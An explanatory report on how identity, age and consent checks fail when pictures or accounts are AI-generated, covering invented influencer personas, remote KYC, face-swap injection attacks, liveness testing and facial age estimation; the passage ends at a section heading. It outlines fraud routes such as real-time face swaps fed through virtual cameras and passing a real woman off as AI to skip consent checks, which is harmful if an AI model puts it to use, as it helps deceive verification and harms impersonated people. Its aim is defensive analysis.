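# Identity, age and consent checks when the person shown or enrolled may not exist

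## What identity, age and consent checks assume about a person

Banks, websites and publishers use identity, age and consent checks to establish facts about a person before they open an account, show restricted material or publish a picture. An identity check ties an account to a named individual, an age check ties a viewer or performer to a minimum age, and a consent check ties an image or recording to the agreement of the person in it. Companies and lawmakers developed most of these procedures when a realistic photograph of a woman meant that a woman had stood in front of a camera. Image generators can now produce such a photograph of a woman who does not exist. Software agents that act online for people are starting to undermine a similar assumption, that a person operates every account.

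### The Emily Hart account

In January 2026 a 22-year-old medical student in northern India, who goes by the pseudonym Sam, started an Instagram account for Emily Hart, a blonde American nurse who did not exist. He described the business to the reporter Morgan Sung in KQED's podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. He made the pictures with Google's image generator and kept Emily in sunglasses because the software drew eyes badly. Within weeks the account had more than 10,000 followers. It directed them to Fanvue, a subscription site that accepts AI-generated creators, where Sam sold explicit images made with the chatbot Grok. He put no AI label on the Instagram account, but says he told paying subscribers that Emily was artificial. Several replied that they did not care. Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med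 student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the magazine WIRED.

Fanvue's rules imply that Sam passed an identity check. Its help page *Passing KYC and creating multiple accounts as an AI Creator* requires an AI creator to supply a valid government ID and a matching selfie, even if the creator's face never appears in the content. If the company followed that rule, it knows who Sam is and that he is an adult.

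The check gives Fanvue no information about Emily, who is not a real person. Ej Dickson, the WIRED writer who found Sam, gave Emily's age as 23 and later as 24 in the KQED episode, and as 20 in a thread on X. Emily has no birth certificate to settle the question. Fanvue also requires identity documents and permission from everyone shown in uploaded content, but Emily's pictures showed nobody real, so Sam had nobody to get them from.

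Dickson reported that Sam had fed a photograph of the actress Sydney Sweeney into an AI tool to help create Emily, who does not exist. An ID, a selfie and a release form do not show that a real woman's picture was used.

### Identity proofing and KYC

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US federal standard, describes identity proofing as linking someone who uses an online service to a particular real-life person with some degree of assurance. It calls for this link wherever somebody must be accountable for an action, such as making a financial transaction or changing the rate at which a dam releases water.

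Before enrolling an applicant, the service first determines that the claimed identity belongs to a single, unique individual among the people it serves. It then confirms that the documents are genuine and that the core details, such as name and date of birth, are accurate. Finally, it confirms that the applicant is the rightful owner of the documents. Online, this last step usually consists of comparing the photograph on the document with a live picture of the applicant's face, plus a liveness check, which tests whether the face comes from a person present at the moment of capture. The standard restricts "subject" and "person" to natural persons, which excludes organisations and things.

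KYC, short for "know your customer", is the legal duty of banks and similar firms to identify their customers, and the checks that fulfil it. Fanvue and other platforms also use the term for their own checks. National KYC laws largely follow a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering. The standard's *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean sister organisation, CFATF, bars financial institutions from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names, and requires them to verify each customer's identity from reliable, independent sources.

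Banks have long had companies as customers. For these customers, the recommendation requires the bank to identify the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The bank must also check that anyone who claims to act for a customer has the authority to do so, and identify that representative. The rules therefore already cover customers that are not people, but they assume that any representative is a person.

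### Age checks on viewers and on people shown

Age checks apply to two groups, through procedures that have little in common. Checks on viewers and buyers are now called age assurance. *ISO/IEC 27566-1*, a guide to the international standard by the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, divides age assurance into three methods, which are roughly age verification (reading a birth date from a record), age estimation (guessing an age from something like a face) and age inference (deducing an age from other facts about the user). BSI (2025), the British standards body, points out that the standard separates the decision about whether someone meets an age condition from the method used to make it, and does not require full identity verification in every case. A site can therefore learn only that a visitor is over eighteen. The check links a person at a device to an age threshold, and assumes that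 the person who passed it is also the person watching.

Checks on people shown in sexual content demand far more. Under the U.S. rules in the Department of Justice's *28 C.F.R. Part 75 Small Business Compliance Guide* (2012), the producer must examine each performer's government-issued picture ID before production, keep a copy of it, and record the performer's legal name, aliases and date of birth, along with the date of production. The two dates must show that the performer was at least eighteen at the time of production. This works because a shoot happens on a particular day with the performer present. A generated picture also has a date of production, but an invented figure has no date of birth. The underlying statute, the U.S. Code's *Record keeping requirements*, does cover computer-manipulated images, but it describes them as "of an actual human being".

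### Consent records

A consent record is evidence that a named person agreed to a stated use of their body, image or voice. If someone other than the account owner appears in a Fanvue video and does not want a Fanvue account, the owner must submit a release form, that person's ID, a full-body photograph, and a headshot in which the person holds a piece of paper with the current date and the account's username. The headshot links a face to a date and an account. It also requires a person with hands to hold the paper, and the form requires someone legally able to sign.

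A person's signature on a consent form can be genuine even if they misunderstood what it covered. Passoja (2026), in *Current Law and the Metaverse*, recalls playing a Belgian geneticist by performance capture for a 2014 *Call of Duty* game. His likeness was then used on a character for combat between players, who did extreme violence to it and with it. He received only his scan and session fees, and he considers the reuse immoral but entirely legal. Passoja holds patents on identity and rights records, so he has an interest in making the problem look large, but the point doesn't depend on his account, because a scan can still be used after the job the person agreed to.

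All three regimes assume that a person is one body, present at one time and able to sign. Identity proofing depends most on the person's presence, performer records on the date, and consent records on the signature.

### Kinds of depicted person

The depicted person is the human figure a viewer sees or hears, whether or not it corresponds to a real person. A source person is a real person whose body, face or voice someone recorded or copied to make the content. In an ordinary photograph, they are the same person.

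- A recorded person stood in front of a camera or microphone, and the content shows that recording.
- A replica is generated content made to look or sound like a particular real person. In October 2026 the adult performer Lily Phillips launched an AI twin of herself, priced at $9.99, that offers fans chats, photos, videos and live calls, as IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reported. There the source person agreed and is selling the result. Many replicas have a source person who never heard of them.
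- Partly synthetic content combines a recording of a real person with generated features, such as a new face on a filmed body. Fanvue tells creators that adding an AI face does not remove the need to verify the person whose body it is.
- An invented person is a realistic figure generated without the intention of showing anyone real. Emily Hart is one.
- A dead person may appear in old recordings or as a replica, and can no longer agree to anything. The law does not always let go at death. New York has strengthened rights over the commercial use of a dead person's likeness, as described by Savare, Sterba and Tijani (2026), in *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI-generated performers in advertising*, and a Danish proposal would protect face and voice for fifty years.

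The line between invented and real people is unclear. New York lawmakers have tried to draw it for advertising in a disclosure law effective 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a "synthetic performer" as a digital asset meant to give the impression of a human performer "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". That test depends on what an audience recognises, but whether there was a source person depends on how someone made the picture. For example, Dickson thought Emily Hart looked a little like Jennifer Lawrence, but the photograph that went into the tool was of Sydney Sweeney.

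### Kinds of account holder

Accounts need a separate list because the account holder and the figure on screen can be different people, or one of them may not be a person.

- A person may open an account as themselves.
- A person may stand behind an invented persona, as Sam did. Fanvue lets a verified AI creator run up to fifteen accounts, against two for a human creator, and does not verify them again for each one. A single selfie can therefore stand behind fifteen women.
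- A synthetic identity is an account identity assembled from real and false data that matches no single real person, for example a genuine tax number joined to a made-up name. It concerns records, and no picture need be involved.
- An AI agent is software that takes actions online for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

One account can belong in both lists and still be hard to classify. Jessica Foster, an AI-generated American soldier, had a million Instagram followers when Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, looked into her OnlyFans account. OnlyFans, the largest site of this type, bans fully synthetic personas. A spokesperson told Silverman that the account belonged to an ID-verified creator. The OnlyFans pictures seemed to show a real woman who hid her face, while the Instagram account used the invented face for advertising. So the business combined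 a photographed body with a generated face, even if no single picture did.

### Three questions

Whoever runs one of these checks wants to know up to three things: whether a person exists, who that person is, and whether they agreed. A depicted person agrees to the content, while an account holder agrees to the account and to what happens through it.

In the table, "has an answer" means that a true answer exists, even if the checker never finds it, and "no answer" means that none exists.

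| Kind | Does a person exist? | Who is it? | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depicted** | | | |
| Recorded | Yes | Has an answer | Has an answer |
| Replica | Yes, the source person | Has an answer | Has an answer, but perhaps no shoot at which anyone asked |
| Partly synthetic | Yes, at least the person filmed | Has an answer for the person filmed; no answer for an invented face | Has an answer for the person filmed; no answer for an invented face |
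| Invented | No | No answer | No answer; a source person, if there is one, is a separate case |
| Dead | No longer | Has an answer | Has an answer for what they agreed to in life; no answer to a new request |
| **Account holder** | | | |
| Person | Yes | Has an answer | Has an answer |
| Person behind an invented persona | Yes, the operator | Has an answer for the operator; no answer for the persona | Has an answer for the operator; no answer for the persona |
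| Synthetic identity | Nobody matches the record, but somebody applied | Has an answer for the applicant; no answer for the record | Has an answer for the owner of any borrowed data, usually no |
| AI agent | Not in the agent; usually a principal behind it | Has an answer for the principal; no answer for the agent | Has an answer for the principal, who did or did not authorise the act |

### Deceived checks and inapplicable checks

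A check is deceived when its question has a true answer but the checker accepts a false one, as when somebody holds a stolen passport to the camera and the bank records the wrong name. A check is inapplicable when its question has no true answer because the person it concerns does not exist, as when a platform asks for Emily Hart's date of birth. Better documents, better cameras or more independent evidence can help against deception. They cannot establish a birth date for Emily, so a platform concerned about her has to ask something else, such as who made her, whose pictures they used, or whether subscribers know she does not exist.

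When someone applies to a bank under a synthetic identity, the name matches nobody, as with an invented woman. But somebody filled in the form, so the question of who is applying has a true answer, and the fraudster has deceived the bank by hiding it. A request for a selfie does not apply to an AI agent. If the agent sends a generated face and a forged passport, however, and the bank enrols it as a human customer, the bank has been deceived, because whether a human applied is also a question with a true answer.

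The Foster account shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart from outside. A week after Silverman's report, OnlyFans told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had removed the account for breaking its rule that all creators be verified human adults. The identity check may have been sound, and the company may have decided that the persona, as distinct from the woman behind it, broke the rule. Or the check may have been wrong about the woman as well. The two public statements are consistent with either explanation. "ID-verified" describes only the account holder, so Silverman also needed the photographs to infer that a real woman was apparently behind the account.

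Whether the person shown exists is the only question that always applies, and a false answer can let an uploader avoid the other checks. Fanvue's *Changelog* (2025) records a rule that real creators may not wear masks or other face coverings that prevent identification, while AI creators may dress their figures in them. The exception makes sense because an invented face has no identity to hide. But a man who films a masked woman and uploads the video as AI-generated avoids the ban on masks, the ID check on her and the release form. If the platform believes him, it will treat questions about her age and consent as inapplicable even though she is real.

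## Remote identity checks on account holders

When someone opens a bank account through a phone app, the bank may never meet them. It has to work out who is applying from typed details, photographs of a document, and a selfie or short video. Image generators have made the pictures easy to falsify. But a fraudster can also open an account under a false name without generating any pictures, and better camera checks do not help in that case.

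### The check, step by step

The applicant types in their details and photographs an identity document. In the US federal standard, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to collect a government identifier, such as a Social Security or driver's license number, and recommend that it also collect a name, date of birth and address. Software then checks the photograph for tampering and, if the document has a barcode or machine-readable strip, compares the data in it with the printed text. The app must capture the document live, as evidence that the applicant has a physical card and is not sending an edited file. Under the standard, the software may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

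In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven such systems, without naming their makers, on Maryland and California IDs and on fakes that its investigators helped to supply. Six of the seven fell short on stopping fakes, accepting genuine documents, or both, according to *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* in the trade publication Biometric Update. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so it accepted fakes at a higher rate than genuine documents.

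Researchers disagree about how much image generators add to this problem. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tried several families of generators and judged the results as a document examiner would. The generators copied the look of a document but not the traces of its manufacture, such as the glittery grain of iridescent ink. He concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forensically convincing AI forgeries. But his study reports no error rates, and a trained examiner is much harder to fool than most of the software in the DHS test. Leading forgery detectors also performed poorly on digital alterations in *FantasyID* (2025), a test set of invented ID cards that carry real people's faces.

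Vinogradov also suspects that underground sellers of fake IDs mostly insert new names and portraits into templates based on real documents, and that AI plays a minor part. However, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document forgery, says that one seller, who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents, used AI to generate them. The difference hardly matters to a bank, because either method produces a picture of a card that no government issued.

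Next, the service compares the applicant's details with records. Temoshok and colleagues accept two kinds of source. An authoritative source is the body that issued the document or number, such as a state licensing office, or a service with direct access to that body's data. A credible source, such as a credit bureau, gathers information from elsewhere and checks it for consistency. The service must also consult death records. It may not use the once-common method of verifying people by quizzing them on their past addresses or loans. Generated pictures can't alter the licensing office's records, so a forged card for a nonexistent person should fail here, provided the service asks the office that would have issued it.

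The service then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a face template, and declares a match if the two lists are similar enough. (Some services also estimate an age from the selfie, which is a separate measurement.) The federal standard allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and at most one failure in 100 when the two pictures show the same person. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reported that DHS tested 16 selfie-matching products with 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all its minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals.

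The false match rate measures how often the software mistakes one person for another by chance, so a low rate is little reassurance against a fraudster who has generated a face from the victim's license photograph. The rate also doesn't apply to a forger who puts his own portrait on a fake license, because the selfie and the license photograph are both of him.

The liveness check happens at about the same time as the selfie. An active check asks the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the pictures. The federal standard requires that fewer than 7% of impostors who show a false face get through. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that four of the 18 liveness products DHS tested met the department's minimum for stopping attacks. One active product stopped every attack but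 refused about 6% of genuine users. The best passive product missed 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier DHS round, one product missed 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, although the median product missed only 2%. Because products vary so much, a bank that buys one without seeing test results can't know how well it works.

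Finally, the service combines the results and accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to an employee. If it accepts, the federal standard requires it to send a notice to an address or phone number it has validated. Someone whose identity was stolen may learn of the theft from this notice. The standard also recommends that the service's fraud and identity staff share information after enrollment, because a pattern of bad payments can reveal a weak check months later.

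### Stolen, forged and synthetic identities

A man who has a photograph of a real woman's driver's license might apply for a loan in her name, using software that puts her face over his own during the selfie. The license is genuine and the records confirm that she exists. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains why this can work. A remote check relies on two functions. Face verification (FV) compares two face images and returns "verified" or "not verified", and liveness detection (LD) takes a sequence of images and returns "detected" if it finds a live person. If both results are positive, the system accepts the applicant as the document's owner. A real-time face swap made from the victim's portrait resembles that portrait, which satisfies FV, and moves with the man behind it, which can satisfy LD. Both checks can therefore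 pass even though the live person is not the woman whose face was matched.

A forger who prints an invented name on a fake license can use his own face throughout, so the selfie matches the license photo and the liveness check correctly finds a living person. The identity check has to detect the fraud through the document or the records.

With a synthetic identity, the records are false. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of someone opening a credit card under a fake name to create a credit file. The next lender can then look up the name and find an address, a history and perhaps several accounts, which all agree because the same fraudster supplied them. If he also uses these records to obtain a real document with his own portrait on it, the document will pass every test for forgery.

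| Step | Real person's identity taken over | Forged document for an invented name | Synthetic identity in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | Often yes | No | Sometimes yes |
| Do the records agree? | Yes, they describe the victim | No, if the service asks the issuer | Yes, because the fraudster created them |
| Does the selfie match? | Only with a false face | Yes, with the forger's own face | Yes, with the fraudster's own face |
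| Is a live person present? | Yes, but with someone else's face | Yes | Yes |

Liveness detection cannot catch a synthetic identity because it checks only that a living person is in front of the camera. The applicant is a living person showing his own face, but the name he gives is not his. The federal standard's table of defenses lists liveness-type checks against identity theft but not against synthetic identity fraud. For synthetic identity fraud, it lists checks of evidence, records and death files, and a comparison of the applicant's face with evidence that the service has already validated.

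Even those defenses depend on the source of the information. Asking the agency that issued a Social Security number whether it matches the name and birth date is a much stronger test than asking a credit bureau whether it has seen the three together before. The death check finds a number that belonged to someone who has died, but not one that belongs to a living child with no credit file. A service can also check how long a phone account has existed, or search its existing customers for the new face to see whether one person has enrolled under several names. None of these checks tests whether a picture is real, so a bank that responds to generated media by spending its whole budget on camera checks could be no better protected against synthetic identities than before.

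Generated media make synthetic identities easier to use in bulk, because one person can give each name a different face. Liveness detection could catch this, because the face shown is generated rather than the fraudster's own. It could also catch an AI agent that poses as a human customer.

### Presentation and injection attacks

A presentation attack shows a real camera a false face or document, using something such as a printed photograph, a mask or another phone's screen. An injection attack replaces the camera's data with other media before the data reaches the checking system, so the false face never has to appear in front of a lens. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions of the injection attack, one using prepared pictures of the victim and the other using live video of the attacker with the face swapped.

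A camera pointed at a screen or mask records physical traces, such as the screen's surface or the mask's edge, that software can learn to detect. Injected video contains no such traces, although it may contain flaws left by the generator. Injection attacks are also easy to repeat, according to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer’s Guide* (2026). The report distinguishes between detecting how false media entered the system and detecting signs of falsity in the media themselves.

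The standards also treat presentation attacks and injection attacks separately, which buyers can easily miss. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, does not cover injection through software that poses as a camera. A product can therefore pass an ISO liveness test and have no defense against injected video. The DHS liveness results above also concern presentation attacks. CEN, the European standards body, has a separate technical specification for injection detection, CEN/TS 18099:2025, but the buyer's guide describes both the detection technology and its standardized tests as still maturing.

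The US federal standard requires protection from both. NIST, the agency that publishes it, added controls for injection and forged media in the latest revision. In every remote check, a service must now:

- use technical controls that raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, for example by detecting a virtual camera, an emulated device or a phone with its security restrictions removed;
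- analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and record which kinds of attack it used in testing and how many got through;
- exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels.

It should also authenticate the camera or use device attestation, in which the phone supplies evidence about its own condition. An employee who conducts the check by video must be trained to spot manipulated media and must ask for random movements, such as passing an object between the face and the camera. The standard sets numerical limits for face matching, document checks and presentation attacks. It sets no maximum miss rate for injection attacks, but requires that the rate be measured and disclosed to client organizations on request. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that even live capture and presentation attack detection do not address every case.

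### What each defense can establish

If device attestation and other checks on capture integrity work, they show the bank that a real camera on an unmodified phone took the picture, but not what was in front of the camera. A fraudster can still hold a screen up to an unmodified phone, but that is a presentation attack, which liveness software has a better chance of recognizing. These checks also catch some honest people who have modified their phones. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using the phone's movement during a selfie as further evidence.

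Random challenges help against prepared videos because a fraudster using one cannot respond to an unexpected instruction. A live face swap can respond, since it follows the movements of the person behind it, but the challenge is still useful if it makes the swap produce visible errors. Firc and colleagues tested whether it does. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, of which 36 were genuine and 72 used live face swaps fed in through a virtual camera. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by a random sequence of gestures. A detector that had not been trained on the two face-swap tools scored both parts.

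The researchers measured the detector's performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 across the gestures. Turning or leaning the head seemed to help most, and changes of expression made no clear difference. With only six people, though, the results for single types of gesture are uncertain. For one tool, AUC was lower during one type of gesture than while sitting still (0.840 versus 0.910). The tool had a feature designed to cope with that gesture, but the researchers did not test it with the feature switched off, so they could not confirm that the feature was the cause.

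The face swaps also responded more slowly, with median times to complete a gesture of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Faster hardware may shrink that gap. The complete system, which combined the detector with other signals, accepted 2.8% of attacks and refused 11.1% of genuine sessions. Those percentages represent only two attacks and four genuine sessions, so they could easily be quite different with more people. There is stronger evidence that a service should test its challenges against current tools and not assume that any unusual request will work.

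The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools in circulation between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those offered a route into a live check. Most of the injection tools seemed unlikely to reliably defeat modern systems that use changing prompts and check the integrity of the app. But the findings on face swaps come from the tools' own documentation, and the sample is now more than a year and a half old. Defenders also need to worry about the best tool available, so the weakness of most tools is only limited reassurance.

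Reading a document's chip is the strongest check against forgery. Many passports contain a chip that stores the holder's details and portrait with the issuing government's digital signature. A phone can read the chip, and the service can verify the signature. Someone who uses an image generator to make a convincing picture of a passport still can't produce a valid signature without the government's secret key. The federal standard's highest grade of evidence requires such signed data, along with an attended enrollment at which the issuer confirmed that the person physically existed.

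A chip does not show who is holding the passport. A thief can present a stolen one and use a face swap to match the signed portrait, so the service still needs the selfie and liveness checks. The chip also doesn't help if the government issued the passport on false records, though the attended enrollment makes that harder. The federal standard's top level of assurance requires the applicant to appear at a controlled site, where a trained employee conducts the check in the room or by video. This removes the applicant's phone as a route for injected media, but it gives up the convenience that led banks to adopt remote checks.

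### How common the attacks are

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reports 8,065 deepfake fraud attempts between January and August 2025, 80% of them in the last four months. That is an average of about 400 attempts a month from January to April and 1,600 a month from May to August. All of the attempts targeted the liveness checks on loan applications at one financial institution, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*.

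This is good evidence that criminals were persistently trying injection attacks on a real lender, but poor evidence of how common such attacks are. A small group that retries all day can generate thousands of attempts. The rise could also reflect better detection. The count omits attempts that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to work out how many succeeded. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people applied for loans in the same months. Group-IB also sells fraud protection, which gives it a reason to publish large numbers.

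Industry forecasts have similar problems. The buyer's guide, which also profiles companies that sell the checks, predicts that injection attempts will rise from 122 million in 2026 to more than 301 million by 2028, when it expects over 4 billion detection checks a year. If both 2028 figures are right, roughly 7% of checks would involve an injection attempt. *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (Lim, 2025) reported that fakes made up over 70% of new enrollment attempts at some firms. Those firms may be unusually attractive targets, so their figures can't be used as an average for banking.

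### What the error rates mean for a million applicants

Depending on the attack rate, the same software can refuse mostly attackers at one firm and mostly genuine applicants at another. If a bank receives a million applications, 0.5% of them attacks, and its checks miss 5% of attacks and refuse 1% of genuine applicants, then 250 of the 5,000 attackers get in. The bank refuses the other 4,750, along with 9,950 of the 995,000 genuine applicants, so about one in three of its 14,700 refusals is correct.

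In general, if *a* is the share of applications that are attacks, *m* the share of attacks missed and *r* the share of genuine applicants refused, then the share of refusals that are correct is

*a*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*r*].

The table works this out for a million applications in three cases. The second uses the error rates from the small study of random challenges, and the third uses the attack rate that Lim reported at some firms.

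| Attack rate | Attacks missed | Genuine applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Genuine people refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 140 | 110,445 | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 1% | 35,000 | 3,000 | over 99% |

When attacks are rare, catching more of them does little to make refusals more reliable. If the bank in the first row caught every attacker, the share of its refusals that are correct would rise only from 32% to 33%. If it halved its refusals of genuine people, the share would rise to 49%. Most of the people such a bank refuses are genuine, so a refusal is a reason to check again. The federal standard requires services to offer a way to contest a failed check and recommends trained staff who can handle cases the software gets wrong. It also permits a demographic group's error rate to be up to 25% higher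 than the overall rate. At the standard's limit for selfie matching, 1.25% of a group's genuine members could fail, compared with 1% overall.

The example assumes that each attacker tries only once, which favors the bank. With a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, a fraudster who tries 14 times is more likely than not to get in. An honest applicant refused because of an old license photograph may fail every time. The bank can counter repeated attacks if it recognizes that they come from the same source, so the federal standard recommends that services identify devices and watch for bursts of similar applications. However, the World Economic Forum found that attackers vary their devices and network connections so that the attempts look unrelated.

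## Age checks on viewers and account holders

An age check need not identify the visitor, so it can collect much less data than a bank's identity check. This is good for privacy but makes a false face harder to notice, because the site may have no portrait or record to compare it with.

### Who has to check

The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep under-18s out. The duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for services that host their users' content. The latter must also keep children away from material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders unless they ban it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, does not accept a visitor's own statement of their age. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 services completed over 69 million checks between July and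 December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

The UK government also plans to bar under-16s from ten large social media platforms from March 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK social media ban*). Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to protect them, and European Commission guidelines from July 2025 recommend age verification for pornography and gambling. The United States has no general federal requirement to check viewers' ages, but many states require pornography sites to do so. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law, which lets sites rely on government ID or transaction records.

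### What each method proves

Facial age estimation software takes a selfie or short video and returns an age, without trying to identify the person. It accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample. Photo ID matching compares a document with a live face to confirm a birth date.

Other methods use records held by another company. A bank can confirm a customer's age. Having a credit card suggests that the holder is an adult, because UK lenders issue credit cards only to adults. A mobile network can report whether an adult has had the phone's content filter removed. Email-based estimation looks for signs that the owner of an address has dealt with banks, mortgage lenders or utility companies. All of these methods assess the age of the account holder, who may not be the visitor.

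Social networks can also use models that infer age from behavior, and four of the nine social media services in the sample relied mainly on them. These models need data on a user's behavior over time, so they can't keep a child from signing up. For some of these services, the number of users treated as children was consistently lower than Ofcom's own estimate of how many children used them. Ofcom's estimates included logged-out visitors, which may explain part of the gap. Ofcom still wants these services to replace or supplement the models unless they have reliable evidence that the models work.

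With a reusable credential, a company or government checks someone's age once and gives them a digital proof to show elsewhere.

| Method | What a pass shows | Whose age it concerns | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face estimation | A face looked old enough | Whoever or whatever supplied the face | Usually until the service decides to check again |
| Photo ID and live face | A document gives a birth date and the face matches it | The person on the document | Usually until the service decides to check again |
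| Bank, card, phone or email records | Another company's records point to an adult | The holder of that account | Usually until the service decides to check again |
| Behavioral inference | Activity on the account resembles an adult's | Whoever has been using the account | The service can update it continuously |
| Reusable credential | An issuer once checked the holder's age | The person who enrolled | Until the credential expires |

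A correct proof of adulthood never goes out of date, but someone else may start using the account, for example if the holder gives their login to a younger brother. Most services in Ofcom's sample store the result with the account and don't routinely check again. Ofcom wants them to consider repeating the check after suspicious behavior or a new login.

### How far face estimates miss

NIST runs a continuing test of age estimation software. Its main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. The most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2014 study had an average error of 4.3 years. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a NIST figure of 3.08 years in September 2026.

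In NIST's 2024 test of age estimation software from six developers, the average error for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That autumn, a newer version from the British company Yoti reduced the best figure to 1.9 years, as Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported. But an error of two years is large when the age limit is 13 or 16. The same version correctly placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group, and it wrongly placed about 8% of children aged 8 to 12 there.

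By March 2026 an American vendor, ROC (2026), was advertising first place for ages 13 to 16. Developers can submit a new version to NIST every four months, so a website may be running a different version from the one that was scored. The UK government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* found that the tools struggle to separate users within narrow age bands and show bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity. It attributes this largely to a shortage of suitable images, especially of children, which researchers can't easily collect for ethical and legal reasons.

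### Buffer ages

Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol, although the legal age is 18. Online services can set a similar buffer age, which Ofcom calls a challenge age. If the software estimates that a visitor is younger than this, the visitor has to pass a second check, often with a photo ID.

To see the effect, suppose that the software's errors follow a normal distribution centered on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. Then someone of age *a* passes a threshold of *T* with probability

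1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 17-year-old passes a threshold of 18 with probability 1 − Φ(0.33), or about 37%. With a threshold of 25 the probability is 1 − Φ(2.67), or about 0.4%. The table gives the chance of passing on the face estimate alone.

| True age | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 21 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |
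| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Buffers send many young adults to a second check. With a threshold of 25, the software sends 99% of 18-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds to one. If a site had equal numbers of visitors of each age from 18 to 25, 82% of them would need a second check, compared with 45% at a threshold of 21 and 18% with no buffer. Buffer ages in Ofcom's sample ranged from 20 to 25, and the most common was 21, which in this example lets through about one 17-year-old in eleven.

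Real software is probably less accurate than the example. If errors are normally distributed, the example's standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years. A mean absolute error of 3.08 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, and 1.9% of 17-year-olds would then pass a threshold of 25. NIST's 2024 results were worse still. In its Challenge 25 scenario, false positive rates on application photographs ranged from 4.7% for the best product to 35% for the worst. One likely reason is that software sometimes makes very large errors, which are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Bias would also raise the rate for some groups. If the software overestimated the age of one group of 17-year-olds by two years on average, 25% of them would pass a threshold of 21, compared with 9% of the others.

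Several of the dating services in Ofcom's sample had no buffer, and neither did four of the five social media services that checked age only before showing adult content. Just over one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on the three most widely used dating apps in December 2025, and the missing buffers may be part of the reason.

A buffer is harder to use with an age limit of 16, because the people it turns away have fewer other ways to prove their age. For the UK's planned under-16 ban, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) lists photo ID, bank records, digital ID services and face estimation as acceptable checks. Credit card, mobile network and email checks don't help, because they only show that someone is 18. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving license, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for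 UK under-16 ban* (2026). If the software underestimates the age of one of them, they may have to get an ID to open an account that the law allows them to have.

### Faces that belong to nobody

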